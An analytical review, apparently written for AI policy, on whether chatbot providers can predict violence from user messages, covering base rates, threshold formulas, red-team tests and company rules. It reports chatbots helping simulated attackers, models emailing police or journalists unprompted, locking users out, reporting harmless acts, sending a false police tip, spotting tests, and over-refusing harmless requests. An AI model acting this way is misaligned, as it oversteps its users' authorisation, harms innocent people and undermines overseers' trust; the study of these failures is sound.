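The base rate is how common the predicted act is in the population being assessed. Large and Nielssen (2011), in *Probability and loss*, showed how much the reliability of a prediction depends on it. They imagined a tool that identifies 80 per cent of the people who will do harm and clears 80 per cent of those who won't, which would be an outstanding result. About one psychiatric patient in ten physically assaults someone in a given year, so about three in ten of the tool's predictions of assault would be right. About one person with schizophrenia in 10,000 commits a homicide in a year, so about one in 2,500 of its predictions of homicide would be right. Killings of strangers are rarer still, and according to Large and Nielssen, hospitals might have to detain 35,000 people with schizophrenia for a year to prevent one.

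Improving a prediction tool only modestly reduces the number of patients who must be detained to prevent one violent act. Buchanan used the accuracy that the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide had achieved in one study to calculate how many flagged patients a hospital would have to detain. If 10 per cent of patients would be violent, the hospital would have to detain five to prevent one violent act. The number rises to 15 for assaults that involve a weapon or cause serious injury, which 3.6 per cent of patients in one large trial committed within six months. Making the tool 20 per cent better at identifying violent patients would reduce the 15 to 13.

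Real populations show the same pattern. *Predictive accuracy of the Violence Risk Assessment Checklist for Youth* reports on young people in hospitals and care homes, of whom about 11 per cent were violent during their stay. The checklist ranked them well by risk of violence, but only 17 per cent of those it flagged were violent.

Raising the cut-off doesn't solve the problem either. *Risk assessment and receiver operating characteristic curves* gives results at each possible cut-off for a sample of 362 people, 26 of whom became violent. A middling cut-off flagged 81 per cent of the violent people, but only about 14 per cent of everyone it flagged became violent. At the highest cut-off, that share rose to 25 per cent, but only one of the 26 was flagged.

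Past violence is the strongest predictor in most of these tools, so they miss most people who attack someone for the first time. If the man in the example has beaten his former partner, the police may know, but the provider probably doesn't.

### What people do after making threats

The man has said something alarming, which puts him in a much smaller group than psychiatric patients or chatbot users in general. *Threats to kill* (Warren, Mullen and colleagues, 2007) traced 613 people convicted in Victoria, Australia, of threatening to kill someone. Within ten years, 44 per cent had been convicted of further violence and 19 people (3 per cent) had committed a homicide, more than 100 times the rate expected by chance. Five of the 613 killed the person they had threatened.

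These figures refute the claim, common in earlier research, that threats are unrelated to later violence. But they don't give the odds for a chatbot user, because each of these people had alarmed someone enough to go to the police and had then been tried. The law in Victoria also required that the threat frighten the victim. For 60 per cent of them, the threat was a minor part of more serious offending. Even so, fewer than one in 100 killed the person they had threatened.

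School threat assessment is closer to what a provider's reviewers do. A staff team investigates a student's threat and decides whether it is transient (a joke or a burst of anger) or substantive (serious enough to need protective action). *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (Kerere, Cornell and colleagues, 2025) covers 14,126 assessments in Florida. An attack followed in 1,533 cases, or 10.9 per cent, and a serious injury in 38, or about one in 370. Roughly a third of the substantive threats were followed by an attack, compared with fewer than a tenth of the transient ones.

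The teams' sorting is therefore informative, though "attack" covers acts of very different severity. *BTAM* (Daviess, 2026), a research review, describes a study of 166 schools in five states in which students attempted violence in 234 cases. Staff or others averted 57 of the attempts. Of the 177 that students carried out, seven caused serious injury and 102 caused none. Two smaller studies found attempts in 2.5 and 17 per cent of cases, so the 10 per cent figure may not hold elsewhere. It may also understate the danger, because the teams were trying to prevent the attacks they predicted.

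Some low ratings were wrong. Daviess describes a Colorado student whom a team had rated a low-level risk despite his history of threatening behaviour. In 2013 he killed another student and himself.

People can mean a threat without planning to carry it out. *The copycat phenomenon after two Finnish school shootings* examined 77 adolescents whom adults had sent for psychiatric assessment for threatening a school massacre. Only three of the threats were jokes, but 60 per cent of the adolescents had made no preparations and 18 per cent showed a clear intention to attack. A reviewer could therefore be right that the man at stage A means what he says and still be wrong to expect violence.

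### Attackers who revealed their plans

In research on mass shootings, "leakage" means telling a third party about an intended attack. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) examined 170 people who carried out such shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. It found leakage in 79 cases, or 46.5 per cent, including 12 of the 13 attackers at schools below college level. Earlier studies, most of them smaller, reported rates between 58 and 87 per cent.

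All of these studies began with attackers and looked backwards, so they show how often attackers make threats. A reviewer needs to know how often people who make threats attack, which can be a very different figure. Peterson and colleagues found 79 mass shooters who had given some warning in 54 years across the whole country, whereas Florida schools alone supplied more than 14,000 threat assessments for one study. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* similarly notes that many people show other warning signs but only a tiny fraction of them go on to attack. To measure how often threats lead to attacks, researchers have to start with everyone who made a threat, as Warren and colleagues did with convicted people.

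Leakage is still valuable evidence, because attackers are far more likely than other people to announce a shooting. But the probability that someone will attack is very small to begin with, so it can rise many times over and still be small.

The results also depend on how leakage is defined. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a review of killings more like the one the man might commit, distinguishes leakage from "leaking", a wider category that also includes preparations and an interest in similar crimes. A wider definition will cover more of the killers, but also more people who never hurt anyone. Even among the 79 mass shooters, only 35 had mentioned a shooting specifically, while the other 44 had threatened violence in general terms.

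Leakage studies also suggest a limit on how many attackers a provider could catch. The public record shows no warning from more than half of the 170 shooters, and most of those who did give one gave it in person. The man who attacked the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018 posted often on a social network, but *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* identifies only his last post as leakage, which he wrote about a minute before he went in. People may confide more in a chatbot than in public, so the share of attackers who reveal their plans could be higher among AI users.

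### Screening 100 million users

Suppose that an assistant has 100 million users, of whom 100 would attack someone. A detector flags 99 per cent of the attackers and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Staff then read every flagged conversation, keeping 90 per cent of the true flags and discarding 99 per cent of the false ones. These figures are invented and chosen to favour the provider.

| Group | Would attack | Would not | Share who would attack |
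|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Users the detector flags | 99 | About 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Users the reviewers keep | 89 | About 1,000 | 8% |

After two excellent filters, about 11 of every 12 people still flagged are innocent, and the filters have missed 11 attackers. A detector with the average accuracy of the violence prediction tools that Fazel and colleagues studied would flag 64 million innocent users.

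The second filter is probably less effective than the table suggests, because the reviewers read the same words as the software. A novelist's convincing murder plan, or a fantasy like Gilberto Valle's, can mislead both. If reviewers threw out 90 per cent of the false flags instead of 99, about 10,000 innocent people would remain, and the share of attackers among those still flagged would drop below 1 per cent. A second filter helps most when it uses evidence from outside the chat, such as whether the user has bought a gun.

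An error rate can also mislead if it is measured per conversation rather than per person. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations, and each user has 100 of them, about 9.5 million in every 100 million users will be falsely flagged at least once, assuming the errors are independent.

The man at stage C has named a woman, a weapon and a day, so he should be compared with other people who write such things, not assigned the example's 8 per cent chance of attacking. Attacks may be much more common among those people than in the whole pool, but nobody knows how common. The base rate also depends on which harm the provider is trying to predict, since assaults are far more frequent than killings. If a provider counts every kind of violence, a larger share of the people it flags will turn out to be violent, but they will be less dangerous on average.

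No AI company seems to have published an error rate for detecting violent intent in chatbot conversations. OpenAI has mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, but even a careful procedure can often be wrong. The closest evidence is about self-harm. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson reports knowing of no highly accurate or universally validated method for predicting self-harm at scale outside clinical settings. Homicide should be even harder to predict, because it is rarer than suicide in the United States.

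If a company does publish a figure, readers should check what it measures. Software can match human reviewers' judgments 99 per cent of the time about whether a message is threatening and still predict poorly who will attack. To measure how well it predicts attacks, someone would have to follow up flagged users, including the ones nobody reported, and search for attackers the software missed.

### A formula for how sure to be

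The certainty a provider needs depends on what it plans to do. Let *p* be the probability that the user will do the harm if nobody acts, *e* the chance that acting will avert it, *H* the size of the harm and *C* the cost of the action to an innocent person. Acting prevents an expected harm of *p* × *e* × *H*. It imposes an expected cost on an innocent person of (1 − *p*) × *C*. The provider should act if

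*p* × *e* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Setting the two sides equal and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p\** = *C* / (*C* + *e* × *H*)

Doctors have used a rule of this form since the 1970s, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before treatment is worth its risks. Violence researchers have begun to draw on the same tradition. *Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis* followed 1,145 people, 11 per cent of whom were violent within a year, and reported a tool's errors at several cut-offs because the right cut-off depends on the decision being made.

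Let a mistaken refusal cost 1 unit and a killing 10,000. These numbers are invented too. Only their ratios matter.

| Response | *e* | *C* | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.05% |
| Refusal of something easy to find elsewhere | 0.02 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Refusal of something the user badly needs | 0.2 | 20 | 1% |
| Referral | 0.5 | 500 | 9% |
| Referral that leads to a quiet visit | 0.5 | 100 | 2% |
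| Referral that leads to an armed raid | 0.5 | 2,000 | 29% |
| Referral that the police can seldom act on | 0.1 | 500 | 33% |

With the basic values, the model may refuse when the chance of a killing is one in 2,000, whereas the provider needs a chance of about one in 11 before it calls the police. The thresholds differ so much because a wrongful referral does 500 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, although a referral is more likely to work. The last row shows that the provider needs to be surer before making a report if the police can't do much with it, because the report would do the same harm to an innocent person with a smaller chance of saving someone.

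In the example of 100 million users, a user flagged by the detector alone has a 0.1 per cent chance of carrying out an attack, which is high enough to justify a refusal but far too low for a referral. Users still flagged after review have an 8 per cent chance, just below the 9 per cent required for a referral. If *e* were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the threshold would fall to 7.7 per cent and the provider should refer them all. A small disagreement about how well the police respond would therefore determine whether the provider reports about 1,000 innocent people.

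Passing the threshold shows only that an action is better than doing nothing. If refusal alone would avert 20 per cent of attacks, and adding a referral would raise that to 50 per cent, the referral contributes 30 percentage points and its threshold is 14 per cent. The provider should apply this stricter test at stage B, where the man is asking for something useful to an attacker. If he asks for nothing at stage C, the model has nothing to refuse, so the referral's threshold should be calculated from its full effect.

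We can't tell from published research whether the risk posed by the man at stage C is above 9 per cent. Fewer than 1 per cent of the convicted threateners in Victoria killed the person they had threatened, but most people who make threats don't also announce a gun and a date, as he did. His risk is more plausibly above the 2 per cent needed to justify a quiet visit. A provider that wants to refer him on uncertain evidence should therefore do what it can to make a quiet visit more likely.

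### Objections to the formula

Nobody has good estimates for most of the inputs. Large and Nielssen complain that risk assessment concentrates on probability and neglects the size of the loss, which depends partly on people's values. They also found almost no published evidence that assessing risk reduces harm, so *e* is not known much better. In the one trial that seemed to show a benefit, psychiatric wards that adopted structured assessment became less violent, but they had been unusually violent beforehand and may simply have returned to normal. *Judgments of predictability, preventability and causation of mental health homicides in England* cites an inquiry in which clinicians judged 11 of 15 killings by inpatients unpreventable, even though the inquiry had promised them confidentiality.

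A frightened provider could also choose numbers that justify what it already wants to do. If it decides that a wrongful referral is one two-thousandth as bad as a killing, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent. That is roughly the chance that a user flagged by the detector alone would attack, so the formula would come close to justifying 100,000 wrongful reports to find 99 attackers. The provider should set its estimates before it looks at a case and check whether it would make the same decision if they were wrong by a factor of five. It would probably still refuse at stage B, but many decisions to refer would change, which is a reason to seek more evidence when there is time.

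Some philosophers would reject the calculation even with perfect numbers. They hold that people have rights that others may not override just because the total benefit is larger, whereas the formula would justify any harm to an innocent person if it prevented a large enough harm. The law seems partly consistent with their view. The middle of Slobogin's range for reasonable suspicion is 25 per cent. For the formula to give that threshold for a police stop with an even chance of preventing a killing, a wrongful stop would have to count as about 1,670 units of harm, a sixth of a killing. Few people think a brief stop is that bad, so the standard probably does more than minimise total harm.

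This is a strong objection to using the formula as a complete theory, but the woman has a right not to be killed, and a rule that ignored probability would protect her poorly. The formula works better as a minimum test. If a referral fails it, the provider expects the referral to do more harm than good and should not make it. If the referral passes, the provider should still ask whether the user has done or said something that makes it fair to single him out, as Ferzan and Slobogin require of the state.

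The formula also leaves out everyone the detector never flags. Software scans the messages of all 100 million users for signs of danger, and some will mind. With *e* at 0.6, referring everyone the reviewers kept would produce a net gain of about 35,000 units. If scanning bothered each user a thousandth as much as one mistaken refusal, the total harm would be 100,000 units, which is more than the gain. So a provider can be right to refer a man whose messages its staff have already read, even if it was wrong to build the system that found him. This sum omits the benefit of refusals and warnings, so it doesn't settle whether scanning is worthwhile.

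Finally, attackers can respond to the policy. If half of them moved to a service that reports nobody, or learned to keep quiet, the reviewers' list in the example would contain about 45 attackers and the same 1,000 innocent people, and the chance that a person on it would attack would fall from 8 to about 4 per cent. Innocent users have less reason to leave, because most don't expect to be mistaken for killers. The people most likely to stay and type out a plan are impulsive or half want someone to stop them. Peterson and colleagues found that mass shooters who gave a warning were more likely than the others to have been suicidal or to have had counselling, and they interpret many of the warnings as cries for help. For such a user, a warning that leads him to talk to someone might prevent more harm than a visit from the police.

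## Tests of how models respond to signs of harmful intent

A warning can prevent an attack only if the model detects that something is wrong. Researchers can test this detection more easily than predictions of violence, because they write the conversations and decide what the imaginary user intends. Most experiments measure whether a model helps a user who seems dangerous. Others give a model an email account and measure whether it reports wrongdoing without being told to.

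### Ten chatbots and a simulated attacker

The best-known test on violence comes from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. In November and December 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. The boys they played were planning attacks such as school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Android Authority's *Only one major AI chatbot actively pushed back on violent attack planning* reports that the conversations moved from signs of mental distress to questions about targets, tactics and weapons. The man in the example similarly goes from rage to asking where his former partner works. The researchers also included clues to the user's motives, such as racist or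 antisemitic language, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

CCDH published the results in March 2026. Across all ten chatbots, about 75 per cent of responses gave "actionable assistance" and 12 per cent discouraged violence. Perplexity helped every time, and Meta AI did so 97 per cent of the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half of their responses. Claude discouraged violence in 76 per cent of its responses. If each chatbot supplied the same number of responses, the other nine discouraged violence in about 5 per cent of theirs on average.

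A chatbot can refuse without warning anyone. My AI usually refused, but Cueto reports in *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* that it made no meaningful attempt at prevention. Cueto counts 720 responses in total, which would be 72 per chatbot. With so few, chance could move Claude's 76 per cent by about ten points either way, but it can't explain the gap between Claude and the other chatbots.

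OpenAI objected that the test conflated public facts with operational help. It has a point, since one of ChatGPT's failures was providing maps of a high school campus, which anyone can find. But the user had already shown an interest in school violence, and a person who knew that would hesitate to give him a map. The objection is weaker for Gemini, which told a user discussing attacks on synagogues that metal shrapnel is usually more lethal. CCDH could settle much of the dispute by reporting separately how often each chatbot gave public facts and tactical advice.

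A more serious weakness of the design is that every imaginary user was dangerous. A chatbot that refused all questions about schools, politicians and rifles would have scored perfectly, though it would be useless to parents and hunters. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said the requests "should have prompted an immediate and total refusal", as quoted in GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. He may be right about these conversations, but the test can't show how many harmless users would be denied help if companies trained their models to refuse more readily.

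The percentages are also out of date. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the test, and Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem. Ahmed argued that Claude's results proved a chatbot could recognise rising danger and push back, and that argument has lasted better.

The published results cover only what the chatbots wrote, so they don't show whether any provider's software flagged the accounts or whether staff would have called the police. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a later test by the same group, in which researchers posed as children in crisis and ChatGPT almost never notified their parents, although OpenAI had promised it would. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, had reported a similar failure a month earlier. Both tests were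 about suicide and self-harm, but they show that outsiders can test an alert from start to finish.

### Telling harmful requests from innocent ones

Other researchers have measured over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, contains 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of them outright. A larger 2024 test, OR-Bench, found that models that refused more toxic requests generally refused more harmless ones too. If a model is safer only because it refuses more requests of both kinds, its refusals are weak evidence that it understands what a user wants.

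A better test varies the user's purpose and keeps everything else the same. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 115 tasks and 20 models. For each task, an AI model wrote an innocent, an ambiguous and a malicious request, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous one. If the task were finding out where someone works, the innocent user might need to deliver court papers, the malicious one might want to ambush a former partner, and the ambiguous one would give no reason. Another model checked the requests, and four human annotators then validated them.

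The researchers measured the share of tasks on which each model stayed safe in all three versions. This share was consistently lower than the model's average safety across single requests, and models with similar averages could differ a lot on it. Privacy and personal data were among the worst categories, while physical harm and weapons were among the best. In the example, the man's question at stage B is a privacy request, so a model that would refuse to discuss the gun might still tell him when she leaves work.

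Small changes in wording often affected whether a model answered safely. The researchers gave each model five phrasings of every ambiguous request. On average, all five answers were safe for 53 per cent of the tasks, all five were unsafe for 21 per cent, and the outcome depended on the phrasing for the remaining 25 per cent. A user who tried all five would therefore have got at least one unsafe answer for about 47 per cent of the tasks. The formula in the previous section assumed that a refusal prevents a fifth of attacks. If a determined user can get round a refusal by rephrasing, the true figure is lower, and the model needs somewhat stronger evidence before the benefit of refusing outweighs the harm to innocent users.

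Vague answers were no safer than direct ones. The automated grader judged 58 per cent of vague answers to ambiguous requests unsafe, compared with 52 per cent of direct answers and 19 per cent of answers in which the model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that. At stage B, a general account of how people trace someone's workplace could still help the man find her. Helping him return her belongings through a mutual friend would meet a legitimate need without telling him where she is.

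Uppaal and colleagues also looked at why models gave unsafe answers. They showed each model the requests it had answered badly, without its answers, and asked what kind of response would be right. Some models still chose an unrestricted answer, which suggests they had failed to detect the danger. Others, notably OpenAI's GPT-5.4, often chose a limited answer or a refusal. For these models, a separate check before the user sees the answer might prevent many failures.

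The experiment used synthetic requests. Each conversation lasted one turn, so the experiment couldn't test whether a model connects a question with something the user wrote earlier. The automated grader disagreed with people most on the ambiguous requests, where its average error was 0.78 points on a four-level scale of harm, compared with 0.56 for a single human rater.

Even with better grading, a user's "intent" in an experiment like this is whatever the researchers wrote into the request. A real attacker can claim to be delivering court papers, and a novelist's request can read like a murderer's. A model could therefore score perfectly by responding correctly to the wording and still misjudge many real users.

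### OpenAI's safe completions

OpenAI responded to this problem by making its models rely less on guesses about intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method based mainly on whether the model's answer would be dangerous. The paper gives the example of a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. OpenAI's older model o3 answered in full when the user phrased the question like an engineering exercise, but refused when the user asked for the same information more bluntly.

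The training has two stages. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a limited answer and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then practises on more requests, and other models score each attempt for safety and helpfulness between 0 and 1. The reward is the product of the two scores:

*reward* = *helpfulness* × *safety*

An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. Some hypothetical scores show what the rule encourages.

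| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer containing dangerous detail | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mostly careful answer with one risky detail | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a clearly dangerous answer gets a combined score of zero however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets a very low one.

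Under OpenAI's policy, the model should still refuse politely if a user clearly says he wants to cause harm, even if he asks for general information that it would give anyone else. At stage A, the man expresses rage but doesn't clearly say he wants to cause harm.

OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with o3 on about 9,000 requests from real ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 points on malicious ones. Since the two models differed in many ways, Yuan and colleagues also trained two smaller models that differed only in the safety method. The safe-completion version did better on ambiguous requests and about the same on malicious ones, although it was slightly worse on malicious requests in the category covering most crimes.

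When the new models failed, their answers were usually less harmful. Of the biology answers that graders marked unsafe, 15 per cent of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 43 per cent of o3's.

CCDH's 2025 report on GPT-5 was less favourable. It found that 53 per cent of the model's answers on topics such as self-harm were harmful, compared with 43 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model. The two results can both be true because the tests used different requests and definitions of harm. OpenAI also had an interest in finding improvement, and CCDH in finding failures. The later results in *OpenSafeIntent* fall somewhere in between. Of the 20 models, GPT-5.4 gave the most help that was both safe and useful, but it scored only 0.56 out of 1. A perfect score isn't realistic, because a model can give little safe help with a malicious request.

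The method works best for information that is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as bomb-making instructions. It helps less when the danger depends on who is asking. For example, the time a woman leaves her office is harmless in a message to a colleague who is giving her a lift. A model can't tell from the answer alone whether it is safe, so at stage B it still has to interpret the man's earlier rage.

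### How people react to refusals

The case for safe completions depends partly on whether people prefer partial answers to refusals. OpenAI asked outside reviewers to compare pairs of answers to 2,000 requests that touched on crime. In the controlled comparison, reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53 per cent of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30 per cent, and the rest were ties. They rated the two models about equally safe. In the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, they found GPT-5's answer more helpful 56 per cent of the time and o3's 32 per cent.

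In a 2025 study by Mingqian Zheng and colleagues, *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 people rated responses to requests under different assumptions about the user's motive. Giving general information without actionable detail cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's supposed motive made very little difference. In a 2024 experiment by Joel Wester and colleagues, people found brief, unexplained refusals more frustrating and less appropriate than refusals that gave a reason or steered them towards something else.

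A model should therefore usually explain a refusal and offer something useful. But none of this work involved people who were planning violence, and the explanations in it were mild. An accusation such as "this looks like a plan to hurt her" might make an angry man reconsider or make him angrier, and it would insult an innocent user. At stage B, before the evidence is strong, the model can instead say "I can't share someone's workplace" and gently ask how the user is coping. It should make the accusation only at stage C, where the possible benefit is much greater.

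### Reporting that nobody asked for

A model running as an agent, with tools such as email, could contact the police or a journalist without being told to.

In May 2025, Anthropic described some of these tests in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour and risks. Anthropic showed the model serious wrongdoing by its users, gave it access to a command line and told it to take initiative or act boldly. The model often locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if a user gave the model incomplete or misleading information. Dubach argues in *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* that most of the outrage came from people who had misunderstood the conditions under which the model acted this way.

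The developer Theo Browne turned the finding into a benchmark called SnitchBench. The model being tested reads the internal files of a fictional drug company, Veridian Healthcare. In the files, at least 12 patients have died from complications of the company's drug, and executives are hiding the deaths from the regulator and planning to delete the evidence. The benchmark has four versions, which give the model either email alone or email and a command line, and either neutral instructions or instructions to act boldly on its values. Software then counts how often the model contacts the government or the media.

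Browne said in July 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 had reported more often than any other model he had tested. The programmer Simon Willison recreated the experiment and concluded that nearly all models would report the company, though the recipients varied. OpenAI's o4-mini logged its concerns and emailed only people inside the company. That is much milder than writing to a regulator or a newspaper, because the company can check the facts before anyone outside learns of the concerns. Willison's trials are evidence that models can report a company, but he ran too few to measure how often they do.

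WhistleBench, a later benchmark, has five scenarios of serious wrongdoing and also counts unauthorised attempts to write files as reporting. It varies the difficulty of the model's main task, the moral tone of the instructions, how closely the instructions prescribe a workflow, and which tools the model has. These are sensible things to vary because a model with a clear job and an approved way to raise concerns may have less reason to improvise.

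*AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on a much wider range of situations. Each of its 330 scenarios gives an agent an ordinary job, such as summarising documents, and a folder of 11 files. Five files contain evidence of something the agent could report, five are routine paperwork, and the last lists contacts inside and outside the organisation. In one scenario, a battery company avoids the word "fire" when it writes about products that have burned people. Other scenarios involve private matters, such as an employee's job search or political beliefs.

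Six of the ten models reported a user without any instruction to do so, and several did it in at least 3 to 30 per cent of cases. After a few rounds of edits to an agent's instructions, models that had reported in under 10 per cent of cases did so in over 75 per cent. The company that sets up an agent can therefore greatly affect whether it reports people. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reported an organisation instead of a user, when it concluded from its instructions that the organisation was spying on its employees. In several cases it emailed outside regulators.

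Anthropic found evidence in 2025 that models may respond more to how a situation looks than to the harm in it. The company released Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the other characters in a scenario to test how a second model behaves. In these tests, models were more likely to report wrongdoing when their instructions gave them more independence, when the wrongdoing was worse, and when the leaders of the company in the scenario were involved. But they also sometimes tried to report companies for plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. A model that reacts to a familiar story about a corporate cover-up could similarly misjudge a user whose harmless messages resemble the opening of a crime novel.

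Models can also influence reporting by coaching whistleblowers, which *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) lists as one of four alignment failures in frontier models. Coaching leaves the final decision to a person, but a persuasive model could still push a nervous employee into making a false accusation. Jeong and colleagues note that the system card for Claude Fable 5 shows Anthropic's models usually refusing a set of tasks that includes surveillance. This is some reassurance that the models would not help employers spy on their staff, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model would report someone on its own initiative.

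Models also differ in how readily they put ethics ahead of a user's wishes. The Decoder's *Same prompt different morals* describes a benchmark in which Claude came across as conscientious, Grok as obedient and GPT as pragmatic. A user whose messages look dangerous may therefore be treated differently depending on the assistant. Instructions can also change how a model responds, and some companies publish rules instructing their models not to report users to outsiders.

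### Why these tests reveal little about future crimes

The reporting tests mostly concern things companies have done or are still doing. In the Veridian scenario, the patients are dead and the memos prove executives hid the deaths. The model has to decide whether to tell someone, but it doesn't have to predict much. At stage C, nobody has been hurt, and the model has no documents, only one man's account of himself. A model that reports Veridian every time might ignore him, or it might report thousands of harmless people who write similar things.

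In the corporate tests, the person using the agent may be an employee who has done nothing wrong, whereas the man at stage C is himself the user and has confided in the model that would report him. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* recognises "anticipatory" reporting, in which an agent acts on what it thinks will happen, but its main scenarios consist of files about an organisation and its staff.

Models may also notice that they are being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell evaluation transcripts apart from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92 on the scale used for violence prediction tools, where random guessing scores 0.5. Newer models are probably better at it. A memo ordering staff to destroy evidence, placed next to a list of journalists' addresses, is an obvious clue that a scenario is a test. A model that suspects a test might report because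 no real person will suffer, or hold back because it expects its developer to disapprove. Either way, its reporting rate in tests would be a poor guide to what it would do with a real user. Models can also make real reports, as a Claude model did in 2026 when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip.

### Experiments that would close the gap

Researchers could start by adapting the matched design of *OpenSafeIntent* to long conversations. They could write several versions of the man's messages, in which he is planning a killing, writing a thriller, or furious but not planning anything, and stop each version at stage A, B or C. The model would be able to answer, refuse, warn, email a friend or contact the police. The researchers would compare its choices with those of trained threat assessors who read the same text. *Mind the Gap* is a useful template because it varies a crime's severity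 and the wrongdoer's closeness across 1,296 scenarios. But it asks models whether they would report someone, and a model with a working email tool might not do what it says it would.

Some versions of a test should contain an innocent explanation that the model can find if it looks. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, a post by the blogger astrangeattractor, gives the example of an assistant that sees someone has removed software tests, possibly to hide faults. The assistant checks the records, learns that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests have replaced the old ones, and files no report. In a test about violence, the innocent explanation could be an earlier chat in which the user outlined his novel. A model that never looked for that chat shouldn't be given the ability to contact anybody.

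These tests would need to be very large, because most real users are harmless. If a model makes no false reports in *n* harmless conversations, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of false reports is below about 3/*n*. A model that made none in 330 harmless conversations could therefore still have a rate of 0.9 per cent, which would mean about 900,000 wrongful reports if 100 million users each had one such conversation. Researchers would need about 300,000 harmless conversations with no false reports to show that the rate is below one in 100,000. Models can easily generate that many conversations, but making them resemble what real people write is much harder.

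Tests with simulated users can't show whether a model identifies people who go on to attack. To test this, a provider could mix past chats of users later convicted of violence with chats from users who wrote similar things and apparently hurt nobody, then ask models and reviewers to sort them without knowing the outcomes. The results would show whether anything in the text separates the two groups, but not how likely a new user is to attack, because the researchers would have chosen the proportion of attackers. The provider would have to protect the privacy of everyone involved, and it should publish the result even if it is embarrassing.

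None of the tests described here measured whether a warning changes what a user does next, so warnings should be tested in an experiment too. A provider could randomly vary the wording for users at stage A, when the danger is low, and see which version leads more of them to calm down or contact a crisis service. Withholding the warning at stage C for comparison would be wrong.

Finally, a provider could test its own reviewers by adding invented conversations, both dangerous and harmless, to their queue and counting how many they judge correctly. Airports test security staff in a similar way, sometimes showing them images of fake weapons on their screens. Outsiders shouldn't try this by posing as people planning a murder, because if reviewers responded as intended, armed police might go to someone's home. The provider can stop a planted case before anyone calls the police.

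## What AI companies' published rules say about refusing and reporting

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document on how they want their models to behave, including towards users who may be dangerous. The companies' policies on when staff may report a user are shorter and much vaguer. Under these rules, a model may refuse the man's request at stage B and warn him at stage C, but the company decides whether to call the police.

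### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic tries to train into its general-access models. Because Claude usually can't check who is writing to it, Anthropic asks it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message in a given setting, and to choose the reply that would be the best policy for all of them.

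The best policy depends on what is at stake and how many senders mean harm. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, because that person could do enormous damage. It can grant others even if most senders have bad motives, because they could do little harm with the answer. The threshold formula for refusals also depends on both factors.

At stage B, Claude should imagine all the users who ask where a woman works after writing that she wrecked their life and deserves whatever she gets. That group is far smaller than everyone who asks where a woman works, and it probably contains a much larger share of dangerous people, along with some who need the address for a court order. Claude can't learn from this exercise how large each share is, and nobody has measured it. The exercise does help Claude word a refusal without implying that this particular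 user is dangerous.

A stated bad intention changes whether an assistant should help, even when the information requested is the same. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude should help a user who asks how to reset the password for an online bank account. It should not help if he asks how to reset the password for his grandmother's account so he can steal her money. Almost everyone who would send the second message intends to steal, so refusing it rarely affects an honest person.

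The man at stage B hasn't stated a purpose, and he could invent a harmless one. In Anthropic's view, someone who lies to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for what follows. This is a fair way to decide how much to blame Claude, but it doesn't protect the woman.

Anthropic wants Claude to "basically rule out" reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. It accepts that such a report could in principle be right once Claude had tried everything else. But it thinks Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, that mistakes could be very harmful, and that society has not prepared for reports from AI systems. Claude can still object, refuse to take part, or use a reporting channel that an authorised person has given it. If a life is at risk, Claude should direct the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever the business deploying it has said.

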